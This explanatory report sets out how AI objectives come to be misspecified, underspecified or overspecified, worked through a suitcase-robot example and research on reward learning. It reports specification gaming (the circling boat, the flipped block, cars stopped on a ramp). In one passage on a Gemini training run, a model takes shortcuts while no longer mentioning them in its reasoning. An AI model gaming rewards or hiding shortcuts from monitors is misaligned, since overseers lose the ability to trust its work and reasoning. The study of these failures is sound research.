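# Misspecified, underspecified and overspecified AI objectives, and how to help people write better ones

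## How an AI system is told what to do

A specification, or objective, defines what counts as success for an AI system. It can be a reward function (a rule that assigns points), a goal, a test, a rubric or a request in ordinary words. The designer is whoever writes it, expert or not. Some tasks are easy to specify. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of picking out the tiles that contain a traffic light in a CAPTCHA, the picture puzzle websites use to keep out bots. For many other tasks, the designer knows what they want but cannot state it precisely.

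An objective can go wrong in three ways. It can make the wrong behaviour score best (misspecification), omit something important, so that good and bad behaviour score alike (underspecification), or require more than the task needs (overspecification). People made such mistakes long before they had machines to instruct. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) begins with the old complaint that firms go on "rewarding A, while hoping for B". The mistake is more serious with an AI system, because its training is a long search for whatever scores best.

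### States, actions and rewards

Most of the precise terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. To introduce these terms, suppose a robot stands by a door next to a suitcase, and its designer wants the suitcase on a desk across the room. This is a simplified version of a task used in *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) to test how well people without AI training could write objectives.

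A state describes the situation at one moment. Here it is simply the list of facts that are true, such as "the robot is at the door" or "the robot is holding the suitcase". Actions change the state, and this robot has five: go to the desk, go to the door, pick up, put down, and exit, which ends the run. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action in every state, including states the designer never expects to see. When the robot follows its policy from the start, the sequence of states and actions that results is a trajectory. The one the designer hopes for has four actions: pick up, go to the desk, put down, exit. (Each action in this toy world has one certain outcome. Usually chance plays a part, one policy can produce many different trajectories, and the agent maximises an average.)

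A reward function attaches a number to each step. Suppose that exiting while the suitcase is on the desk earns 50 points and everything else earns nothing. The agent's task is then to make the total discounted reward as large as possible:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ for the second and so on, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the four-action run earns 50 × 0.9³, or about 36.5. If the robot first walks to the desk and back with empty hands, the run takes six actions and earns 50 × 0.9⁵, or about 29.5. Without discounting, both runs would earn 50, so the reward would not favor the shorter one.

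An optimal policy is one that gets the highest possible total reward under the reward function. There may be several. For example, if every reward is zero, every policy is optimal.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the learning with a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. At first it switches the heater on and off roughly at random, and the temperature swings widely. Over many attempts, heating the room when it is cold earns more points, so the thermostat gradually comes to do that more often. Nobody writes down when to switch the heater on or off. The points are the only instruction the thermostat gets, which is why a mistake in them matters so much.

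### Goals and reward functions

Another way to tell an AI system what to do is to give it a goal, which is a set of facts that must be true at the end. "The suitcase is on the desk" is a complete goal. A planning program searches for a sequence of actions that makes it true, and in the simplest version of planning, the best plan is the shortest one.

A designer who specifies only a goal doesn't have to plan the route, but can't control it either. Suppose there is a wet patch between the door and the desk, and the robot should go round it. A goal that describes only the end of the run can't express this, because the suitcase finishes on the desk either way, and the shortest plan goes straight across the patch. With a reward function, the designer can subtract 30 points for stepping on the patch. Rani and colleagues prove a more general version of this point: some trajectories are not optimal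 under any goal but are optimal under some reward function. This result is weaker than it sounds. The proof uses a reward function that is zero everywhere, which makes every trajectory optimal, so the wet-patch penalty is better evidence of what reward functions can express.

A simple way to turn a goal into a reward function is to reward the robot on exit if the goal holds, give it nothing otherwise, and use discounting to favour short runs. Rani and colleagues also state the conversion as a proposition, but their formula rewards each fact in the goal separately, so a robot can score more by satisfying only some of them. Suppose the goal has two facts, each worth 50 points, and one of them, that the door is closed, is already true. A robot that exits at once gets 50 points. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that finishes the whole job in eight actions gets 100 × 0.9⁷, or about 47.8,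 so leaving immediately is the better policy. A discount factor closer to 1 would fix this, as would giving the reward only when all the facts hold.

### Why designers reward more than success

A correctly written reward for success alone is faithful, because the agent can earn it only by doing the job. But it is hard to learn from. The agent starts out acting more or less at random, and until a run succeeds, every attempt scores zero and none looks better than any other. With five actions to choose from at each step, the chance of picking the right four in order is 1 in 625. For a job of twenty actions, the chance of picking a particular sequence is about 1 in 95 trillion.

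Designers therefore add reward shaping, which gives extra points for progress along the way. Suppose the robot gets ten points each time it picks up the suitcase. If it repeatedly picks the suitcase up and puts it down, it earns ten points on every second step, and if nothing ends the run early, its discounted total is 52.6. Delivering the suitcase earns 10 + 36.5 = 46.5, so the optimal policy is to stay at the door and repeat the pickup forever. With a bonus of five points, delivery earns more than repeated pickups, 41.5 compared with 26.3. A designer who hasn't calculated these totals will discover the problem only by training the robot and watching it.

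*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent steering a boat in the video game Coast Runners, with a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The boat went in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race. Potential-based shaping rewards provably do not change which policies are optimal, but the boat's reward was not potential-based.

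Designers depart from the true aim to avoid slow learning, and also because often nobody can write the true aim down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table. Its designer has to build the reward out of sensor readings, but no sensor measures "clean". So the designer uses a proxy reward, something measurable that usually goes along with the aim. In one Lego task that Krakovna and colleagues discuss, the designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block upside down instead.

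### What the designer wants, writes and gets

Building on earlier work, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three versions of an objective. The ideal specification, or the designer's wishes, is a perfect description of what the designer wants, which is usually not written down. The design specification, or blueprint, is what the designer wrote. The revealed specification, or behaviour, is the objective that best fits what the system ends up doing.

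For the suitcase robot with the ten-point bonus, the ideal is a suitcase on the desk soon, undamaged, with nobody tripping over it. The design is 50 points for delivery and ten for each pick-up. The robot's behaviour reveals that it seeks pick-ups, which the design rewards, so the fault lies between the ideal and the design. Misspecification, underspecification and overspecification are all faults of this kind. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, a post by DeepMind researchers, divides the gap between ideal and design into two parts. The first comes from the format, since even the best possible goal or reward function may fall short of the ideal. The second comes from the designer's failure to find that best one. The wet patch belongs to the first part, because even a carefully written goal would not have kept the robot off it.

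An agent can also learn something other than what the designer wrote, which is a gap between the design specification and the revealed specification. Shah and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization. In their clearest example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. The reward function, which was correct throughout, rewarded each correct sphere and penalized each wrong one. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It kept receiving penalties and did far worse than it would have by moving randomly, even though it could observe its past rewards.

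Changing the training sometimes helps with this, but rewriting an already correct reward does not. In a small grid game by the same researchers, agents earned points for apples, lost points to monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step runs, when monsters were nearly always present, kept hoarding shields after the monsters were gone, but agents trained on 100-step runs with the same rewards did not.

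Shah and colleagues call the feedback in such cases "underspecified", meaning that the training data fit more than one goal. An underspecified objective is different because its own wording leaves open which goal is meant, however varied the training. It is also not always possible to tell which gap a failure belongs to. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained on people's preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. That looks like misgeneralization, but the people judging its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so the objective itself may have favoured the advice. Shah and colleagues do not decide between the two explanations.

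### Learning the reward from comparisons

A designer can also train a model to infer the reward function from people's judgments instead of writing it. The usual tool is the preference query, in which a person sees two trajectories and picks the better one. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The contractors typically took three to five seconds to judge a pair. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices while the agent trained on the network's current scores. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

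Turning "A is better than B" into numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

R_A is the sum of the rewards the model assigns to the steps of clip A, and R_B is the same sum for clip B. Suppose the robot carries the suitcase towards the desk in clip A and scores 3, while in clip B it wanders and scores 1. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is then 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or 88%. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. If the person picks A, the penalty is 0.13 and the scores hardly change. If the person picks B, the penalty is 2.13, and training pushes B's score up and A's down. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings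 in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so scores of 103 and 101 would also give 88%. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore cannot distinguish a reward function from the same function with ten points added to every step. The suitcase robot, however, would behave quite differently under the two, because with ten extra points a step, dawdling for ever is worth 100 and prompt delivery only 70.8. Christiano and colleagues set the level by convention, rescaling their learned rewards to average zero, because the comparisons give no evidence about it.

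A learned reward is still a proxy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, warns that reasonable annotators disagree, and that they may prefer a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or a confident answer that is wrong. A reward model trained on their choices will learn the same preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging such a model by how well it predicts new comparisons and by the behaviour it leads to, and advises against treating its raw score as a measure of worth. Learning from preferences means the designer does not have to write a reward formula, but the gap between the ideal and the design remains, and some of it now comes from the annotators' judgments.

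Tests and rubrics have the same role for language models. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes rewards from exact matches in mathematics and unit tests in programming. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines a rubric's reward as a weighted sum of scores on its criteria, the same form as a reward function with weighted terms. Once the model is in use, a written request tells it what to do, and gaps in the request also affect its behaviour. In *AM-Bench* (2026), leaving out the constraints in a request or making them vague lowered agents' task completion by only 2.1 percentage points but their compliance by 73.

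## What separates misspecification, underspecification and overspecification

In *On Specification Data*, a talk at a machine-learning workshop in July 2025, Booth named overspecification, underspecification and misspecification as the faults that specifications are prone to. Rani and colleagues, including Booth, define all three exactly in their comparison of goals and rewards. The suitcase robot is simple enough to test these definitions on.

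### Definitions built on one target trajectory

Rani and colleagues imagine a designer who has one particular trajectory in mind, which they write as τ (tau), in a world where every action has one certain outcome. To condense their definitions, let B be the set of trajectories that optimal solutions produce under a specification O. Then:

- O is correct if B contains τ, and misspecified if it does not.
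- O is underspecified if it is correct but B also contains other trajectories.
- O is overspecified if τ is the only trajectory in B, and some smaller specification also has τ as its only optimal trajectory.

The size of a goal is the number of facts in it, and the size of a reward function is the number of its non-zero entries. Each entry pairs one fact with one action, so "fifty points for exiting while the suitcase is on the desk" is a single entry.

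This report adds the words "if it is correct". The paper introduces underspecification and overspecification as two ways a correct objective can still be flawed, but its formal definition of underspecification doesn't mention correctness. Read literally, that definition would also cover nearly every misspecified objective, because if the best trajectory isn't τ, it must be some other one.

### The suitcase robot, case by case

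Suppose a single corridor joins the door to the desk. The target is the four-action run: pick up the suitcase, go to the desk, put it down, exit. Under the goal "the suitcase is on the desk", this is the only shortest run, so the goal is correct and not underspecified. The goal is also as small as it can be, because a goal with no facts in it is already true at the start, and the robot would just leave.

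Adding "the robot is at the desk" makes the goal overspecified. The robot has to walk there anyway, so the best run stays the same, and the goal now has two facts when one would be enough.

Suppose the designer adds "the robot is holding the suitcase" instead. The suitcase can't be on the desk and in the robot's grip at once, so no plan reaches the goal, B is empty, and the goal is misspecified. Listing facts that are true only partway through a run was the most frequent goal-writing mistake in the paper's user study. The same two facts cause a different problem in a reward function. If each earns 50 points on exit, the robot's best policy is to pick up the suitcase and exit immediately, which earns 50 × 0.9 = 45 points, while delivering it earns only 36.5. A planning program would report that it had found no plan, but the learning agent gives the designer no such warning.

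Now suppose there is a second corridor of the same length, and the robot has a separate action for each route. The designer's target run uses the left corridor. The goal "The suitcase is on the desk" is now underspecified, even though its wording hasn't changed, because it has two equally short solutions. As with the wet patch, no goal can determine the route, but a reward function can, by subtracting a point for using the right-hand corridor.

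A reward function that is zero everywhere is correct by this definition, because every policy is optimal under it, including the one that produces τ. It is also as underspecified as possible, since it gives the robot no reason to do anything in particular. "Correct" here means only that the specification permits the target, but a designer usually wants the robot to have a reason to prefer the target. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) sets a stricter standard, under which a reward function is misspecified if even one of its optimal policies violates the designer's expectations.

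Because the bar is low, the zero reward was enough for Rani and colleagues to prove that reward functions can express trajectories that goals cannot. A more useful claim would be that, for any possible trajectory that never returns to an earlier state, some reward function makes it the *only* optimal one. If rewards can depend on the whole state, this is true and almost as easy to prove. The reward function gives zero for each step of the target trajectory and subtracts a point for any other step, so the target totals zero and any run that departs from it totals less. The paper, however, defines a state's reward as a sum over its separate facts. This is less flexible, so the stronger claim would need its own proof there.

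### When extra freedom does no harm

The goal in the two-corridor room is fine if the designer doesn't care which corridor the robot uses. The definition still classes it as underspecified, because any difference from a single target run counts.

Software engineers often leave such freedom on purpose. MIT's *Designing Specifications* (2025), a reading for a programming course, describes a function that returns the position of a value in a list. If the value occurs several times, the specification can allow any of those positions and let whoever writes the function choose. The course calls this specification "underdetermined" and treats it as normal. It advises making a specification strong enough to be useful to the people who rely on it, but weak enough that a program can satisfy it.

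The obvious fix is to replace the single target with a set of acceptable behaviours. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) had already defined a task this way, as a set of acceptable policies. But two policies may differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. They then earn the same total reward, so no reward function can favour one over the other. The paper gives an example of a task that is impossible to express for this reason alone. Comparing trajectories instead of policies avoids the problem, since both policies produce the same trajectory. However, once chance plays a part, a single policy can produce many trajectories, and the definitions would have to be rewritten in terms of policies.

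### Why size is a poor measure of overspecification

Rani and colleagues worry that overspecification might shrink the set of optimal policies and keep an AI system from finding creative solutions. Their definition doesn't capture this harm, because it requires τ to be the only optimal trajectory under both the overspecified objective and the smaller objective it is compared with. Both objectives therefore select the same behaviour, so the extra requirement rules out no optimal behaviour in that environment.

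An overspecified goal can fail when the environment changes. Suppose the office installs a button-operated belt that carries a suitcase from the door to the desk, and then closes the corridor for repairs. If the goal is "the suitcase is on the desk", the robot presses the button. If the goal also includes "the robot is at the desk", no plan can achieve it, even though the belt could still deliver the suitcase.

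An overspecified reward function can go wrong less visibly. The paper's second proposition would convert the two-fact goal into 50 points on exit if the suitcase is on the desk and another 50 if the robot is at the desk. In the original room, delivering the suitcase earns 100 × 0.9³, or 72.9, while walking over empty-handed and exiting earns 45, so the robot delivers it. Now suppose someone leaves five boxes on the desk, and the robot needs one action to push each aside. Delivery then takes nine actions and earns 100 × 0.9⁸, or 43.0. Walking over empty-handed still earns 45, so the robot stops delivering. If only the suitcase's position were rewarded, delivery would earn 21.5 and everything else nothing. The extra reward for the robot's position therefore makes the reward function misspecified in the cluttered room, though it was harmless in the original one.

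Designers can't always avoid this by writing more carefully. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single reward function that works in all of them.

Counting entries also means classifying a reward function as overspecified when the additions are useful. A five-point bonus for picking up the suitcase adds entries, but it leaves delivery as the best run and may help the robot learn. The count also doesn't depend on the size of the numbers, so a ten-point bonus, which ruins the behaviour, adds as many entries as a five-point one.

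### The older meaning in software engineering

Software engineers described the same faults decades earlier, and their account of overspecification is better in one respect. In *A technique for software module specification with examples*, Parnas (1972) aimed to describe a piece of software precisely and completely enough that other people could write programs to work with it without further information, and to include no more information than this requires.

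In 1985 the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer published a list of "seven sins of the specifier", adapted from a 1979 French article. *Object-oriented requirements* (Naumchev, 2019) restates the definitions. Silence is a feature of the problem that the text doesn't cover. Overspecification is text that describes features of a possible solution instead of the problem. Noise is text with no relevant information, contradiction is a pair of incompatible requirements, and ambiguity is wording that allows at least two readings. Forward reference is using an idea before defining it, and wishful thinking is requiring something that nobody could realistically check.

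By Meyer's definition, "the robot is at the desk" is overspecification because it is true of only one way of doing the job, carrying the suitcase by hand. This is why the problem appeared with the belt. A fact that holds however the robot does the job, such as "the desk is in the room", would only be noise. Counting facts doesn't distinguish between the two, although only the first is likely to cause trouble later. The impossible goal, with the suitcase both on the desk and in the robot's grip, is a contradiction in Meyer's list.

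Meyer's main example also shows that a text can contain too much and too little at the same time. In *The Formal Picnic approach to requirements* (2018), Meyer recounts how the computer scientist Peter Naur described a small problem, breaking a text into lines of limited length, in a few sentences that didn't say what to do with a word longer than a line. Two testing experts, John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart, replaced them with a careful version four times as long. Their version never properly defined a line, but it explained how to handle end-of-text characters, a detail that mattered only on certain computers of the time. *On formalism in specifications* (2016), in a commentary on the 1985 paper, quotes Meyer's verdict that overspecification can be "annoyingly close to silence". Meyer's own version, translated into mathematics and then back into English, was half the length of Goodenough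 and Gerhart's.

Under the definitions in Rani and colleagues, no objective can be both overspecified and underspecified, because an overspecified objective has exactly one optimal trajectory and an underspecified one has several. Every correct goal in the two-corridor room is underspecified, so none counts as overspecified, however many needless facts it contains.

### Comparing two sets of behaviours

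Comparing two sets makes all three faults easier to see. A is the set of behaviours the designer accepts, and B, as before, is the set the specification rates best. This comparison is an explanatory device, not a fourth formal definition. In practice, nobody could list everything in A.

| How the sets compare | Fault | Example with the suitcase robot |
|---|---|---|
| B lies entirely outside A | Misspecification | With ten points per pick-up, the robot stays at the door for ever |
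| B lies partly inside A and partly outside | Underspecification | Two corridors are equally short, and one of them is wet |
| B lies inside A but leaves out good solutions | Overspecification | A penalty keeps the robot out of the right-hand corridor, though either would do |
| B and A are the same | None | Two corridors are equally short, and the designer accepts both |

Underspecification and overspecification can also occur together, when B lies partly outside A and also leaves out good solutions. Suppose the designer writes "carry the suitcase to the desk" in a building that has the belt, a dry corridor and a wet one. The wording excludes the belt, which would have been fine, and allows the wet corridor, which would not.

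Comparing A and B doesn't reveal a needless requirement that makes no difference yet, like "the robot is at the desk" in the original room, unless A and B are redrawn for a different room. Leaving part of A out of B also isn't always a fault. Discounting drops slow deliveries from B, which is no loss to a designer who accepts slow deliveries but prefers fast ones. A would have to be a ranking to express that preference. Abel and colleagues also study such rankings, which let a designer separate great policies from passable ones and passable ones from policies to avoid.

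Researchers disagree about how closely A and B should match. For a set of acceptable policies, the standard test in Abel and colleagues requires the two to be equal, so every acceptable policy must be optimal and every other policy must score strictly less. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) uses one list of policies that must be optimal and another of policies that must not be, so a policy on neither list can have any score. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, require only that B lie inside A. They also widen B to include every policy that scores within a small margin of the best, which is sensible because a trained agent may well stop slightly short of the optimum.

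Equality sounds like the ideal, but it is sometimes impossible. Suppose the robot makes one delivery in the morning and one in the afternoon, and the designer wants it to use each corridor once a day to spread the wear on the carpet. The acceptable policies are left then right (LR) and right then left (RL). The robot's state doesn't include which corridor it used in the morning, so the reward for the afternoon trip can't depend on it, and the day's total is just the morning's reward plus the afternoon's. It follows that

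$$\text{LR} + \text{RL} = \text{LL} + \text{RR}$$

because both sides add up the same four rewards. If LR and RL both earn the maximum, M, then LL and RR must add up to 2M. Neither can exceed M, so each of them earns M too, and the robot may wear out one carpet with a perfect score. This is a version of an example in Abel and colleagues.

If the robot's memory stays the same, the designer can either leave all four policies tied, which is underspecification, or reward left in the morning and right in the afternoon. The second option makes LR the only optimal policy and gives up RL, which is also good. It is still clearly better here, and it satisfies the condition that Banihashem and colleagues set. The conflict disappears if the designer can add to the state whether the robot used the left corridor that morning.

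Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, most of them with four states and three actions, and checked which sets a reward function could match exactly. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no match, and the share with a match fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient procedure that either finds a matching reward function or shows that none exists. Some calculations are still hard when B only has to lie inside A. Banihashem and colleagues look for the smallest change to an existing reward function that achieves this, and prove that even an approximate answer is computationally hard to find in general, partly because the number of acceptable policies can be enormous.

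### One omission under two labels

The wet patch shows why people often disagree about which label to use. Suppose the left corridor is dry, the right one has water on the floor, and the objective is 50 points for delivery, with no mention of water. Leaving out the water is the same mistake whatever the lengths of the corridors, but its effect depends on them. If the corridors are equally long, both routes earn 36.5, so the robot may take either and the objective is underspecified. If the dry route takes one more action, it earns 32.8, so the wet route is the only optimal one and the objective is misspecified. If the wet route is longer, the robot stays dry and the omission does no harm.

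When the objective is a goal, leaving something out tends to make it misspecified. Suppose the designer wants the suitcase on the desk and the door closed, but lists only the suitcase. The best plan is the shortest, and closing the door takes an extra action, so the intended run is no longer optimal and the robot leaves the door open. Rani and colleagues describe a goal that lists only some of the required facts as underspecified, but score it as incorrect. Omissions can also do far more damage. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which optimising an incomplete objective makes the overall value of the outcome to the designer arbitrarily low.

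When a request is written in ordinary language, researchers usually call the problem underspecification, whatever the result. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) takes the idea partly from the philosopher Paul Grice's work on conversation in the 1970s and partly from a 2020 machine-learning paper by D'Amour and colleagues. It warns that gaps in an instruction can lead language-model agents to make unfounded assumptions and act on them in risky ways. Used this way, the term refers to gaps in the text and leaves open whether the harmful action scores better than the intended one or only equally well.

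Kenton and colleagues use "misspecification" more broadly, for any mistake a designer makes in implementing the task. For a reinforcement learning system, they count the training environment and the learning algorithm as part of the specification, along with the reward function. Underspecification and overspecification are also misspecification in this sense. The narrower sense is more useful for repairs, because it distinguishes an objective that makes the robot choose the wet corridor from one that only fails to rule it out. When the two routes are equally long, a penalty of a hundredth of a point for stepping in the water is enough to make the dry route the only optimal one. If the dry route is a step longer, the same penalty changes nothing, and the designer has to work out how much a dry floor is worth.

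## Misspecified objectives and why the best-scoring behaviour can be wrong

An objective may be misspecified because its weights are wrong, it measures the wrong thing, it measures in the wrong place, or it rests on a false belief about the environment. The first three categories come from a taxonomy in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which illustrates each with a traffic example. The taxonomy is still in use, for instance in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026).

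### Wrong weights

Suppose a city wants its driverless cars to make short journeys and to avoid hard acceleration, which raises carbon emissions. The reward function has a term for each, but the weight on acceleration is too small. Pan and colleagues call this misweighting, meaning that the reward measures the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance.

A small error in a weight often does nothing. Say the designer thinks one hard acceleration is as bad as one extra minute of travel, but the reward function charges only 0.8 points for it:

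| Driving style | Minutes | Hard accelerations | Cost to the designer | Cost under the reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 20 | 4 | 24 | 23.2 |
| Brisk | 18 | 7 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Aggressive | 15 | 10 | 25 | 23.0 |

This reward function is correct for a less skilled agent but misspecified for a more skilled one. An agent that can manage only the calm and brisk styles will drive calmly, as the designer wants, and would switch to brisk only if the weight fell below two-thirds. A more skilled agent can also drive aggressively, and that style scores best, although the designer would still prefer the calm one.

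### Wrong stand-ins

Congestion can mean long journeys or slow-moving cars. Because the two seem interchangeable, a designer who wants short journeys might reward high average speed instead. Pan and colleagues call this kind of error ontological, meaning that the reward uses a different quantity to capture the same concept.

In one experiment, trained agents controlled cars joining a simulated highway from a ramp. A joining car makes the cars behind it slow down, and some of the agents stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there. Average speed went up, but so did average journey time.

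Average speed and average journey time can rise together, as a made-up example shows. Ten cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it joins, all eleven travel at 25 metres per second and cover the next 1.5 kilometres in 60 seconds. If it stays put, the other ten travel at 30 metres per second and take 50 seconds. The average speed is then 300/11, or 27.3 metres per second, which is higher than if the car had joined. But if the car waits for ten minutes, the average journey time is (10 × 50 + 600)/11, or 100 seconds, up from 60. Stopping one car takes at most one eleventh off the average speed, but that car's journey time grows for as long as it waits.

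The racing boat that went in circles is the classic example of a bad stand-in for the real goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the score came from the game, which gives points for hitting targets and none for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Their agent instead circled a lagoon with three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into others, but it still scored on average 20% more than human players. The flaw matters much less when people play, because most would try to finish the race whatever earned points.

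Google ran into the same kind of error in 2026 with a language model. Many such models write out their reasoning before they answer. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways to satisfy the grader without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to this written reasoning. The penalty was supposed to measure how often the model took shortcuts, but it also measured how often the model mentioned them. A model can reduce such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them.

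According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open talk of shortcuts fell by 61% over the run, while features of the solutions that tend to go with shortcuts rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved greatly. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the misapplied penalty caused the drop in the first run. That first run was small, and no production model came out of it.

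Changing the penalty's weight would not have solved the problem, because a larger penalty also increases the incentive to stay silent. The penalty has to measure something else. Google cites this case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### Wrong scope

A reward can measure the right quantity in too few places. If monitoring every road costs too much, a city may measure speeds on its highways alone. The agent can then raise its score by pushing congestion onto local streets, where no sensor records it. Pan and colleagues call this a scope error. A reward can also cover too little time. If it counted only rush-hour delays, for example, the agent would raise its score by holding cars back until rush hour ended.

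Scope errors are hard to notice from the score, because every number in it is accurate. To find one, the designer has to look at the places or times that the reward leaves out. It also helps to ask where the agent could move a problem so that the reward doesn't count it. Leaving out a whole concern, such as safety, is a form of underspecification instead.

### False beliefs about the environment

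A designer can also choose sensible terms, weights and scope and still be wrong about how the environment works. Mechergui and Sreedharan base their definition of misspecification on this possibility. They describe the task both as the designer believes it to be and as it is. The designer's expectations are limits on how often the agent visits certain states. For example, the frequency might have to be zero for a dangerous state and above zero for a goal.

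A reward function looks right to its designer if every policy they think it could produce meets all their expectations in the environment as they imagine it. The paper's term for this is "human-sufficient". Such a reward function can still be misspecified, because an optimal policy may break one of those expectations in the actual environment.

In the paper's example, an agent has two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The designer has mixed them up, so they reward pressing the unsafe switch, and the agent ends up in the unsafe state. Rewarding the other switch would work, but the designer would reject that reward because they believe it leads to disaster. This example proves the paper's first theorem, that sometimes no reward function both looks right to the designer and works for the agent.

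The proof depends on the fact that, in this example, the designer can reward pressing a switch but not arriving in the safe state. Rewards attach to actions, and the agent can't act once it reaches an end state. If the designer could reward arriving in the safe state, the mix-up would do no harm, because the agent would get there by pressing the switch the designer didn't expect.

Rewarding outcomes doesn't remove the problem in every case, though. Suppose a delivery robot has two speed settings. Out of every 100 parcels, the designer wants at least 45 to arrive intact and at most 10 to break, and the rest can wait at the depot. The speed dial is one notch slower than the designer thinks:

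| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer believes | 50 intact, 10 broken | 60 intact, 12 broken |
| What really happens | 40 intact, 8 broken | 50 intact, 10 broken |

The designer will approve only a reward function that favours setting 1, because they think setting 2 breaks too many parcels. The real robot needs one that favours setting 2, because setting 1 delivers too few. But in both rows, when the dial is turned from 1 to 2, the robot delivers ten more parcels intact, breaks two more and leaves twelve fewer at the depot. The change in expected reward is therefore the same in both rows, whatever values the reward function assigns to each outcome and to the use of each setting. If the change is positive, the designer rejects the reward function. If it is negative, the robot uses setting 1 and delivers too few parcels. If it is zero, the settings tie and the robot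 may choose the wrong one.

Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it no longer makes sense to talk about one true reward. To the designer, the reward they wrote is the true one, because it produces the right behaviour in the environment they have in mind. This is a problem for inverse reward design, which tries to infer a single true reward from the written one. The designer's expectations of the agent, however, are the same in the imagined environment and the real one, so Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm asks the designer which states the agent should visit or avoid.

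The conclusion is a little too strong. If someone explains the switches to the designer, the designer will approve a reward for pressing the other one. "True reward" could mean the reward the designer would approve if they understood the environment, and the theorem doesn't rule that out. The theorem does show that a designer's approval is weak evidence that a reward function will work, unless the designer also knows what the agent's actions do.

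A designer who knows the environment can still wrongly predict which policy will score best, and the definition covers that mistake too. OpenAI's researchers had a working copy of the boat game and still didn't foresee that the boat would circle in the lagoon to collect points.

### What happens as agents become more capable

In the driving example, the flaw in the reward did no harm until the agent was skilled enough to exploit it. Pan and colleagues tested whether this happens in general. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic; setting the level of COVID restrictions for a population modelled on Austin, Texas; giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes; and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy, scored them on the true reward, and repeated this with neural networks of different sizes. The largest had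 between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those cases it fell suddenly, at the size where the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively. The researchers call this a phase transition. On the highway with the ramp, smaller networks let the car join the traffic, but larger ones kept it from joining.

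| Kind of error | Proxies tested | True reward fell with larger networks | The harmful proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 | Too small a penalty for changing lanes |
| Wrong stand-in | 4 | 3 | Speed for journey time; health and economy without political cost; health risk for the patient's costs |
| Wrong scope | 1 | 1 | Speed measured only near the ramp |

Wrong weights did the least damage, which fits the arithmetic of the driving example. But nine proxies are far too few to give reliable rates, and the researchers chose which ones to test. The table also covers only network size. In the table, a Riverraid reward that put too little weight on smooth movement counts as harmless, but when the researchers trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

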